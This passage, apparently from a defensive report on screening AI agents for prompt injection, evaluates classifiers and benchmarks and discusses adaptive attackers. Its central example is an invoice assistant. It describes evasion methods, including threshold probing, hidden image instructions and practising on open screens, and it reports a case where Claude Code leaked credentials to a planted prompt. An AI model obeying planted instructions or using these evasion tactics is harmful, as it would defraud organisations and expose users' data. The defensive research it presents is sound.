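In Google's staged system, the probe decides more cases on its own. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds. The probe passes inputs that score below the lower one and flags those that score above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between, which made up about 8% of inputs in one configuration.

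Screening in stages lets more attacks through, because the second stage checks only what the first flags and can wrongly clear some of it. Anthropic's system for judging agent actions in Claude Code also has two stages. Adding the second cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a small set of 52 real cases. A company that screens in stages should therefore measure the errors of all the stages together.

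### Watching the account instead of the input

An attacker who wants to get past a screen can send variants until one scores just below the threshold. Each attempt looks like a harmless text that happened to come close. Munirathinam's tracker counts these near misses for each source and keeps a running average that gives recent inputs more weight:

new average = λ × (1 for a near miss, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × old average

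With λ at 0.2, ten near misses in a row would raise the average from 0 to 0.89. Once the average exceeds a limit, the tracker lowers the threshold for that source until the near misses have stopped for a while. In Munirathinam's test, where the normal threshold was 0.7, one source sent ten inputs that scored 0.65. The screen then blocked an eleventh input from that source that scored 0.63, but passed an input with the same score from another source.

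The tracker needs little computing power, but it relies on identifying the sender. It would work fairly well for employees with company accounts, but much less well for the invoice mailbox, where a fraudster can use a new address for every attempt.

The screen also wouldn't detect someone copying the model with ordinary queries, which requires a monitor that tracks how many queries each account sends and how varied they are. The monitor would flag an employee who normally asks about a few dozen suppliers and suddenly submits thousands of unrelated invoices. It might also flag a colleague who is moving old records to a new system, so a person should check before anyone closes the account.

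### Images

Researchers faced the same problem earlier with pixel changes that fool image classifiers. One kind of detector, called feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image and again after smoothing it or reducing its colours. An ordinary photograph gets nearly the same result both times. Malicious pixel changes often stop working after this processing, so the detector flags an image if the two results differ widely. This requires at least one extra run of the classifier per image. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors of various kinds, which showed that a detector's success against older attacks is little evidence that it will catch new ones.

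Now that models can read text in pictures, attackers have the easier option of writing the instruction into the image. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic's classifiers look for commands hidden in images and interface elements as well as in text. Munirathinam mentions SnapGuard, a 2026 detector for web agents that examines screenshots. For scanned invoices, the company should check that its screen and its model receive the same input. If the screen receives only the extracted text while the model receives the scan, any instruction that the extraction missed will reach the model unchecked.

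### Two alternatives to screening

Developers can also train the model itself to ignore embedded instructions. Anthropic does this with reinforcement learning, training Claude on simulated web pages that contain planted instructions and rewarding it when it recognises them and refuses to comply. This protects the model wherever the text comes from, and it adds no separate component that could block a harmless invoice. However, only someone who can train the model can do this, and the invoice still enters the same sequence of tokens as the company's instructions. Anthropic writes that protection in the model layer "will never be 100% effective".

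The other alternative keeps untrusted text away from whatever decides which actions to take. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code ranks each input by its source. The operator's instruction ranks highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. The code chooses the operation from the highest-ranked instruction and allows an outside action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. A web page can't raise its own rank, however official it sounds, so the code doesn't need to recognise an attack.

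The model still needs the content of the lower-ranked inputs, so a separate step reduces them to plain factual statements. In Shkolnikov's example, the operator asks for a summary about the Sydney Opera House, and a web page contains both the fact that guided tours are available and a command to output something else. The system removes the command, keeps the fact and attributes it to a web source. Shkolnikov can prove that untrusted text never determines the operation, but can only measure how often the removal step works. The extra processing reduced answer quality by about 4% on clean inputs.

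For the invoice assistant, the company could fix the sequence of steps in code: extract the amount and date, look up the supplier, and prepare a payment. A planted instruction then couldn't add a step that emails a price list to a competitor. It could still corrupt the values the assistant extracts, and the removal step might well keep a fraudster's account number because it is a plain factual statement. The payment software should therefore still take account numbers from the register. The fixed sequence would also prevent the assistant from carrying out a reasonable request in a supplier's email, such as sending a copy of last month's receipt, unless the company had planned for it.

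Screening is the easiest of the three to add because it requires no change to the model or the agent, but Liu recommends it only as a filter alongside system-level defences. Combining them makes sense because they fail for different reasons. If a reworded attack gets past the classifier, the code may still block the resulting action.

Some attacks arrive through the user, whom all these defences trust. *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. Along with routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A screen had nothing unusual to find, because the instruction came from the user. Shkolnikov's design can give pasted text a lower rank, but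 only if the software can distinguish it from what the user typed. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials where the agent couldn't reach them.

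## How well do input screens work in tests?

Testers run a screen on texts they know to be harmless or malicious, and count its mistakes in each group. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious texts the screen flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts it flags. Judging a screen takes both rates, since a screen that flags everything has a TPR of 100% but also an FPR of 100%.

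Moving the threshold changes both rates, so researchers often compare screens at the same FPR, usually 1%. To get the "TPR at 1% FPR", they find the threshold at which the screen flags 1% of the harmless texts, then measure the share of malicious texts that score above it. The best classifier that Liu tested in October 2026 reached 82.2% on simulated office tasks. However, almost all real traffic is harmless, so when volume is very large, even a 1% FPR produces many false alarms.

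### What a 1% false-positive rate costs

Suppose a large company's agents receive 100,000 tool outputs a day, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. With a TPR of 82.2% and an FPR of 1%, the screen catches 82 attacks and misses 18. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, which makes 999 false alarms. The share of flags that are real attacks, called precision, is then:

82 / (82 + 999) ≈ 0.08

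An employee who checks the flags would find about one real attack in every thirteen.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. The screen correctly classifies 98,983 of the 100,000 outputs, so its accuracy is 99.0%. If the company switched the screen off, accuracy would rise to 99.9%, because the 100 attacks would be the only errors.

Many papers report F1 instead, which combines precision and TPR into one number between 0 and 1:

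F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

F1 accounts for false alarms, but the score depends on how many harmless texts the tester included. The screen in the example would have an F1 of 0.90 on a test set that is half attacks, but 0.14 on the company's traffic with the same threshold.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces the base-rate argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting network intrusions. Yet *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half still used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part.

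False alarms add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the segments of a long invoice. If each output has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the software stops a task at the first flag, it will wrongly stop about 10% of harmless tasks with ten outputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰), assuming independent errors. In practice the errors probably cluster. For example, one supplier's unusual invoice layout might set off the screen every month, while other suppliers' invoices never do.

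The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, trained a classifier with eight billion parameters and measured its TPR at four false-positive rates. Applied to the 100,000 outputs in the example, their rates would give these results:

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms per day | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
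| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 100 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 50 | 49% |

The company would have to miss about half the attacks before about half its flags were real.

Low precision is not much of a problem when volume is low. If the invoice assistant reads 1,000 invoices a month, a 1% FPR means ten false alarms, which an employee can check in about an hour.

### How rare are attacks?

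One attack per thousand outputs is an assumption, and the true rate varies widely between places. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for almost 4,000 known phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. This is a lower bound, since the search could only find wordings on the list. At that rate, if an agent read pages at random, a screen with a TPR of 82.2% and an FPR of 1% would raise roughly 1,500 false alarms for every attack it caught.

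The search also flagged harmless text. Of 27,860 phrase matches in that web archive, Khodayari and colleagues judged 12,075 to be real injections. Many of the others were in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Google ran a similar search and found that most of the initial hits were harmless, so it had a language model sort them and people check the results.

Neither search gives the rate for a company's invoice mailbox. Many of the injections on the web are pranks or site owners' attempts to keep AI crawlers away, while an attacker who writes to the mailbox may want money. The rate can also change quickly. Google saw a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, and one fraudster could send a mailbox more attacks in a morning than it had received all year. The company should therefore work out the cost of a screen for several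 attack rates.

### Fifteen classifiers inside simulated agents

Liu examined whether a screen's score on a public benchmark predicts how well it will work inside an agent. The study covers fifteen classifiers, most of them widely downloaded, and two language-model judges.

The first difficulty was finding texts that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, includes the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs. Nobody had planted anything malicious in the simulated data, so all 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless.

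Liu then inserted attacks wherever AgentDojo allows them, reran the same calls and labelled an output malicious if it had changed. Liu had first tried the simpler method of searching the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo inserts line breaks when it formats long texts, so the search labelled every output containing one of the attacks as harmless.

The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. It contains no attacks, so Liu added instructions from a public collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which an outside seller might write. The third, BIPIA, hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. It's the one people have used to compare screens.

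The first two columns below show false alarms at each screen's default threshold. The other three show the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) on each benchmark.

| Screen | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
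| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is the clearest example of a screen that does well on one test and poorly on another. It caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, far more than any other screen, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. If a company chose PIGuard to protect an office agent because of its BIPIA score, the screen would block more than half of all harmless tasks at its default threshold. With a threshold strict enough to prevent that, it would miss nearly every attack.

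Liu compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When classifiers were ranked by attacks caught, it was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. With only fifteen classifiers, the 0.28 could be chance.

False alarms were more predictable. They ranged from none to over 90% of harmless outputs across the screens, but a screen that raised many on AgentDojo usually raised many on τ-bench too (correlation 0.67). However, a screen's false alarm rate on ordinary prose didn't predict its rate on these outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. For the invoice assistant, a good result on suppliers' emails is therefore no evidence of how a screen will perform on entries from the supplier register, which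 look more like database records.

The two judges caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers. Liu tried only one wording of the question, but in *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) gave a judge four prompts and it caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the prompt. The model caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but with that prompt it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from BIPIA.

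### What the classifiers had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for the benchmarks. Liu found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 31% of the benchmark's harmless emails. The attacks in Liu's test were not among them, because BIPIA reserves half of its attacks for testing. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of emails and tables, so the test inputs were much like the training data.

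Having trained on an attack did not help PIGuard catch it when the text around it was of a new kind. Liu could also check whether PIGuard had memorised attack phrases, because its training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, written as short prompts instead of parts of a tool output. Inside τ-bench outputs, PIGuard caught those 53 attacks 52.1% of the time and the other nine 55.8% of the time.

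The classifier from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five datasets used to train it and found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks, but the search could detect only exact copies and may have missed paraphrases. The training data did resemble the agent benchmarks in form, since it contained documents and tool responses with instructions planted in them.

Even this classifier caught only 37.7% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark. Nearly every screen missed most of the attacks that asked the model to do an unrelated task, one that is harmless in itself but can still run up the company's bill. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best screen 39%, and all the others at most 20%.

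Changing the format of the text can reduce false alarms with little effort. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's FPR at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many attacks as before. With the threshold set for a 1% FPR, it still caught only 3.0% of attacks, so reformatting doesn't make up for training a screen on the wrong kind of text.

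### PIDS-Bench and harmless text about security

Shire and Kim instead studied single prompts in English, paying most attention to harmless ones that a screen might mistake for attacks. Their benchmark, PIDS-Bench (September 2026), has a main collection of 35,000 texts and five stress sets. One set holds 1,472 harmless prompts that mention security, system prompts or instructions, 872 from public collections and 600 written for the test. The other four contain attacks disguised with swapped or invisible characters; prompts from medicine, law, finance and programming; prompts in unusual formats; and a balanced sample of six attack types.

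Three classifiers were trained on the main collection, and four existing ones were also tested. The best of the three new classifiers had an F1 of 0.988 on texts held out from training, but it flagged 31.4% of the harmless prompts from public collections and 48.1% of the specially written harmless prompts.

A likely explanation comes from the simplest of the three classifiers, which counts words and word pairs. Words such as "disregard", "internal", "guidelines" and "hidden" add a lot to its score. A harmless request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85. Shire and Kim couldn't inspect the two neural classifiers in the same way, but those made similar mistakes.

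Shire and Kim aimed for an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate (FPR) of at most 10% on the harmless prompts from public collections. None of their own classifiers met both targets at any threshold. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, their best classifier's lowest FPR averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In one run, about a third of the harmless security prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so a threshold that let them through would also let many attacks through.

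The stress set contains only prompts on awkward topics, so these figures don't estimate what a company would see in daily use. On ordinary harmless text, the best classifier flagged 1.2%. Even at that rate, most flagged prompts would be harmless if attacks were rare. With 999 harmless prompts for every attack, the same ratio as in the example of 100,000 outputs, Shire and Kim calculate a precision of 7%, meaning that 7% of flagged prompts would be real attacks.

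Adding 419 harmless examples that resembled the specially written prompts to the training data cut the false positive rate on those prompts from 48.1% to 0.1%. The rate on prompts from public collections barely changed, going from 31.4% to 31.0%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Two existing classifiers appear in both studies, and the results for them are almost opposite.

| Screen | PIDS-Bench attacks caught | PIDS-Bench harmless public prompts flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% FPR | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged |
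|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 85.8% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 30.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 36.9% | 10.2% | 69.4% | 0.6% |

The difference in thresholds exaggerates the contrast a little, but most of the disagreement remains. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 caught 58.6% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs in that test. Taken alone, the results in Shire and Kim favour ProtectAI v2, but those in Liu are a reason to reject it.

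Both results can be right because the two benchmarks use very different texts. AgentDojo's attacks are mostly the explicit overrides that Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect, while PIDS-Bench includes role play, false context and requests for secret data. Neither benchmark measures a general ability to spot attacks. A screen does well on inputs that resemble its training data, and the 419 added examples had the same effect on a small scale.

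Fomin tested probes, which read a model's internal activations, on 18 collections of harmless and malicious text. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. The AUC was 0.996 when the training data included some texts from every collection, and 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole collection at a time and tested the probes on it.

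The drop was larger for some collections than for others. In a collection of ordinary business emails from the energy company Enron, the probe flagged 0.8% of the emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't. The second figure is more relevant to a company whose emails no developer has seen. Fomin also found that a simple classifier could tell which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time, so a probe can get a high score partly by recognising the source.

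The same thing had happened to the first version of Prompt Guard. Meta reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but when Jacob and colleagues ran it on their own collection, it caught 12.8%.

Even for one screen with one purpose, the rate of false alarms depends on the requests it receives. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's screen against weapons-related requests flagged 1.5% of the harmless questions in one chemistry test and 26% in a harder one. A school might therefore find the screen acceptable, while a chemical company might find that it flags too many harmless questions.

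### Testing a screen on the company's own traffic

The company with the invoice assistant can copy Liu's method. It could take a few thousand past invoices, run the assistant's usual lookups and score every text the screen would check. An employee should read whatever the screen flags, since an old invoice might contain an attack that nobody noticed. The company can then plant instructions in copies of the invoices, repeat the lookups and see which changed texts the screen catches.

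The threshold should be chosen on one part of this data and the error rates measured on another. Liu chose the thresholds using the same harmless texts as in the test, which biases the results in the screens' favour. Jacob and colleagues did much the same and later wrote that they should have used separate data.

The test also needs to include enough harmless texts. The Horizon-Labs classifier flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but a classifier with a true FPR of 0.9% would get the same result about one time in twenty. At 100,000 outputs a day, that rate would produce about 900 false alarms. As a rule of thumb, no false alarms in n independent texts means the true rate is probably below 3/n, so the company would need about 3,000 harmless texts to show a rate below 0.1%. It would need more if most of them came from a few suppliers who use the same template every month.

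Small samples also make the TPR at 1% FPR unreliable, because a few texts determine the threshold. One of Liu's judges caught 55.3% of the AgentDojo attacks on this measure, with a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2%. A few harmless outputs with high scores caused most of that uncertainty.

The company has to decide which kinds of attack to include, and this choice can change the overall result more than the screen does. Munirathinam ran one set of pattern rules on three public collections. The rules caught about 92% of explicit attempts to override instructions but only 35% to 45% of subtler planted ones. Overall, they caught between 55% and 85%, depending on the collection. The company should report results for each kind separately and include polite notices of new bank details among the attacks.

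Liu and Shire and Kim all used fixed attacks written before the tests began. An attacker who adapts to a particular screen would get more past it, so their detection rates are best read as upper limits. The false-positive rates don't depend on the attacker, so a company can trust the rate it measures on its own invoices as long as its suppliers keep sending the same sort of invoice. It should measure again when it adds a new supplier portal or starts buying in another country.

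## How far do input screens hold against an attacker who adapts?

Suppose a screen catches 82 of 100 fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows or probes the defence and changes the attack in response, looks for one of the 18 it misses and keeps sending it, so the screen's detection rate against this attacker is close to zero. A result on fixed attacks is therefore an upper bound on protection, because the attacker can use anything in the test set as well as anything the testers didn't think of. A clumsy fraudster might do worse than the test set, but the company can't count on its attackers being clumsy.

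An attacker who adapts can succeed far more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past all twelve published defences they tested, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

Readers learn little from the word "adaptive" alone, because an attacker can adapt with three attempts or three thousand. Zhou and colleagues recommend that testers fix the threat model, give the attacker full knowledge of the defence, and report the computing power and number of queries the attack used. Before testing the invoice assistant, the company might write down the following.

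| To specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | A payment to an account number that isn't in the register |
| Knowledge | How the screen works, including its weights if the developer has published them |
| Access | Can email invoices, but can't change the register or the standing instructions |
| Feedback | Sees any reply from the assistant, but not the screen's score |
| Budget | 200 invoices from up to 20 addresses |

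Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the screen can be realistic. A fraudster can download an open screen such as Prompt Guard 2 and practise on it privately, with no limit on attempts.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker for agents that browse the web. The attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and can change a pop-up and certain pages but not the user's task. The attacker has ten rounds of queries, and the feedback can include the defence's explanation of its verdict. A real fraudster would rarely get such helpful feedback, but might well make more than ten attempts.

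Testers should also define success before they see any results. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) does this, and resets the agent's environment before each attempt so that traces of a failed attempt can't affect the next one. Many benchmarks let a language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results then depend on the judge's prompt and on models that change over time. The company can avoid this problem by checking the payment queue for account numbers that aren't in the register.

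The attacker's skill also affects the result. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), an existing automated attack succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while a newer one succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. The attacker's query budget mattered more. The most resistant model withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries, but 66% at the full budget. A low attack success rate may therefore be due to a weak attacker or a small budget rather than a good defence.

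### What repetition does to a 2% risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 50% in 35, and 87% in 100. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 5%, the company would need a screen that lets through no more than about one attack in 2,000. To demonstrate that rate by the 3/n rule of thumb, a tester would have to run about 6,000 independent attacks, and the screen would have to catch them all.

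In practice, an attacker's repeated attempts are rarely independent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, against which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some of the tested situations were much harder to attack than others, so attackers kept failing in the same ones.

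Correlation between attempts can greatly change an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a fraudster has one trick, and there is a 10% chance that the screen is vulnerable to it. If the screen is vulnerable, each attempt succeeds 20% of the time. A single attempt then has a 2% chance of success, as before, but a hundred attempts have only a 10% chance, because repeating the trick is useless if the screen isn't vulnerable to it. A fraudster with ten unrelated tricks who tried each ten times would have about a 61% chance. A tester who measured only single attempts would find a 2% success rate in all of these cases.

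*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that an automated attacker did better when it kept a database of strategies and updated it as it went. The chance of success can therefore rise from one attempt to the next, in which case the formula for independent attempts would underestimate the risk.

### Rate limits and bans

A company can reduce the number of attempts even if it can't improve the screen. Rate limits slow an attacker down, which gives employees time to notice, but a ban can stop the attempts altogether. If every failed attempt raises a flag and the company closes an account at the first flag, an attacker with a single account has only a 2% chance of ever succeeding.

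However, false alarms would also close accounts. With a false-positive rate of 1%, an honest employee who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of losing access. If the company waited for three flags before closing an account, that chance would fall to about 8%, while the attacker's chance of success would rise to about 6%. These figures again assume independent errors, and an employee whose job involves unusual requests would be more likely to lose access.

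Bans are suited to employees, who have one account each, but they do little to protect the invoice mailbox, because a fraudster can keep changing email address. The company can at least withhold feedback from people who send invoices. If it never tells them that the screen flagged an invoice, or how high the invoice scored, a fraudster can still send variants but can't easily tell which ones came close to passing. Neither measure helps against a fraudster who practises on a downloaded copy of the screen and sends only the finished attack.

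### How many defences have faced such tests

Zhou and colleagues counted how often researchers test defences under demanding conditions. They searched databases for work up to June 2026 and found 2,316 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they kept 91 studies, then added 29 by following citations and running further searches. Of these 120 studies, 52 cover attacks, 18 cover measurements or benchmarks, and 50 cover defences. One author classified them all from their full texts, and another independently classified a random 30. The two agreed least on whether a study had tested adaptive attacks, but even there agreement was fairly good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

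Only 15 of the 50 defences had been tested on a production service, compared with 45 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Most defences have therefore been shown to work only on models the researchers ran themselves.

Zhou and colleagues marked adaptive testing as not applicable to 22 of the 50 defences, mainly cryptographic and privacy methods. Of the 20 defences meant to keep a model's behaviour within its policy, which include input screens, five had faced a full adaptive evaluation, seven a partial one and eight none. The team chose these 20 partly for their prominence, so lesser-known defences may have been tested even less. A company that buys a screen should ask the vendor for an adaptive test result and the budget used in the test, and should expect that many vendors won't have one.

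### A proof about fast filters

Where past defences have failed, someone may still build a better screen. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that an efficient screen for malicious prompts does not always exist.

Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns a filter that judges prompts before they reach a model. The filter's developers may query the model while they build it, but the filter can't use the model's weights or internal workings. It must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. The researchers defend the speed condition by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter was safe.

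According to the theorem, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output and no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell them from the harmless ones. The adversarial prompts take about as little computing to produce as harmless prompts. The proof relies on the model being able to run a calculation too long for the filter.

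In the theorem, "much faster" means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, where t is roughly the time the model spends on each token and ε is some constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took 10¹² steps, the theorem would apply to filters that took well under a million steps. A screen that uses a hundredth of the model's computing power might be too slow for the theorem to cover, and a judge as large as the model certainly would be.

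The theorem proves that at least one such model exists, without showing that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They also point out that in 2016 an attacker used a weakness once regarded as theoretical to steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. That precedent is a reason to take the theorem seriously, but it doesn't show that the invoice assistant has the same weakness. The theorem gives no detection rate for any real screen, though it does rule out a general guarantee that a fast enough filter can protect any model without access to its internals.

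The condition about varied prompts suggests restricting input as a practical precaution. A supplier portal that accepts only a supplier number, an amount and a date allows very little variety compared with free text in an email. The theorem probably doesn't apply to the portal, and those fields have hardly any room for an instruction anyway.

Two further theorems don't require the speed condition and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient computation. They apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. They therefore matter more to a company that doesn't trust its model's supplier than to one mainly worried about malicious invoices from strangers.

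### Does the cryptographic assumption still stand?

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Ball and colleagues use a 1996 design in which the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping the remainder after division by a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) treats any other shortcut as equivalent to finding the primes, a problem known as factoring. Ball and colleagues more cautiously note that decades of experience support the assumption but nobody has proved it.

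*Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) still lists this design among the available constructions. RSA encryption also relies on products of two large primes. Rumours that AI had broken RSA spread in November 2026, but Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they were false.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had both found real weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms (Anthropic, 2026). bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that a widely used version of RSA remains unbroken.

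The assumption therefore still holds on the public evidence, which is incomplete. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the 1996 design. Researchers have built other time-lock puzzles on lattice problems, which may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues do not settle whether their theorem extends to these puzzles. If the assumption failed, this proof would no longer hold, but existing screens would be just as easy to fool.

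### What defenders can still do

The theorem concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't cover screens that read the model's activations. *BASIS* (2026) describes a screen with two probes that read the model's attention, the part of its computation that determines how strongly each token influences others. One probe detects whether a text contains an injection, and the other predicts whether the injection will work. The screen can therefore let through an invoice with a planted instruction that the model would have ignored. The screen was effective across six models and eight types of attack, including adaptive ones. But *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites earlier work in which attackers evaded detectors based on activations, so access to the model's internals doesn't make a screen secure.

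Developers can also put more resources into the screen. Anthropic had people spend an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype protected by its constitutional classifiers. Zhou and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. This is much stronger evidence than a score on fixed prompts. But it applies to jailbreaks on a limited set of topics, so a company can't assume the same method would recognise a false account number in an otherwise ordinary invoice.

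Adding layers of defence lowers the risk from repeated attempts. If a screen misses 2% of attacks and the model obeys 10% of those that get through, 0.2% succeed, which gives an 18% chance of at least one success over 100 independent attempts. But an attacker can look for a text that gets past the screen and that the model will also obey, such as a polite notice of new bank details.

Developers no longer promise to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a statement quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. Anthropic and David C of the National Cyber Security Centre have been similarly cautious. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, states that "Prompt injection is not solved."

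This makes it more important to limit what a deceived model can do. CaMeL, a system designed for this purpose, plans an agent's actions from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence them. Narisetty and colleagues report that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that no injection succeeded within the threat model its developers set. But they warn that researchers have tested such systems mostly on fixed attacks, the same practice that made earlier defences look strong.

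Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On an agent built from a small open model, Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adaptive attack had a success rate of only 2.6%. This probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of Progent, since an attacker who knew the fixed attacks could have used those instead. The team describes the result as one small data point and leaves stronger attacks for later work.

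Action limits have an advantage over screens when an attacker keeps trying. If account numbers come only from a register that the assistant can't edit, the hundredth poisoned invoice is no more likely to redirect a payment than the first. The fraudster may then switch to another goal, such as inflating the amount on an invoice from a supplier account they control. To stop that, the company would also need to check each amount against the original order.

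## How do an organisation's privacy and security requirements become testable?

An organisation's requirements come from law, standards, contracts and its own decisions about which data is sensitive and how much risk to accept. Laws and standards cover many organisations, so they rarely give the numbers a tester needs. The company with the invoice assistant therefore has to turn a phrase like "withstand attacks" into a test that the assistant can fail.

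### What the company already knows

The company can start by describing how its staff handle invoices today. Antipenko and Matulevičius (2026) use a very similar case in *Agentic Architecture for Formalising Security Risk Elicitation*. An office worker explains that suppliers email invoices as PDFs, which the worker saves in a shared folder for the accountant. The worker never mentions security, but the description raises questions about input validation, secure communication, storage and access control.

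Antipenko and Matulevičius propose AI agents to ask those questions. One interviews the worker and picks out each step, such as receiving an invoice by email. Another checks the step against general rules about how organisations work and records a warning if information is missing, such as whether the shared drive is encrypted. A third links the warnings to known patterns of attack. This is only a design so far, but a person could follow the same steps without AI.

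The company also needs a data classification, which sorts information by the harm its disclosure would do. It might class its postal address as public, suppliers' prices as confidential, and a diagnosis in a clinic's report as restricted to two people in personnel. Without this classification, a tester who gets the assistant to quote a supplier's price won't know whether that counts as a leak. The company's risk appetite, the amount of loss it is prepared to accept, affects how strict each test should be.

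### What the law requires in late 2026

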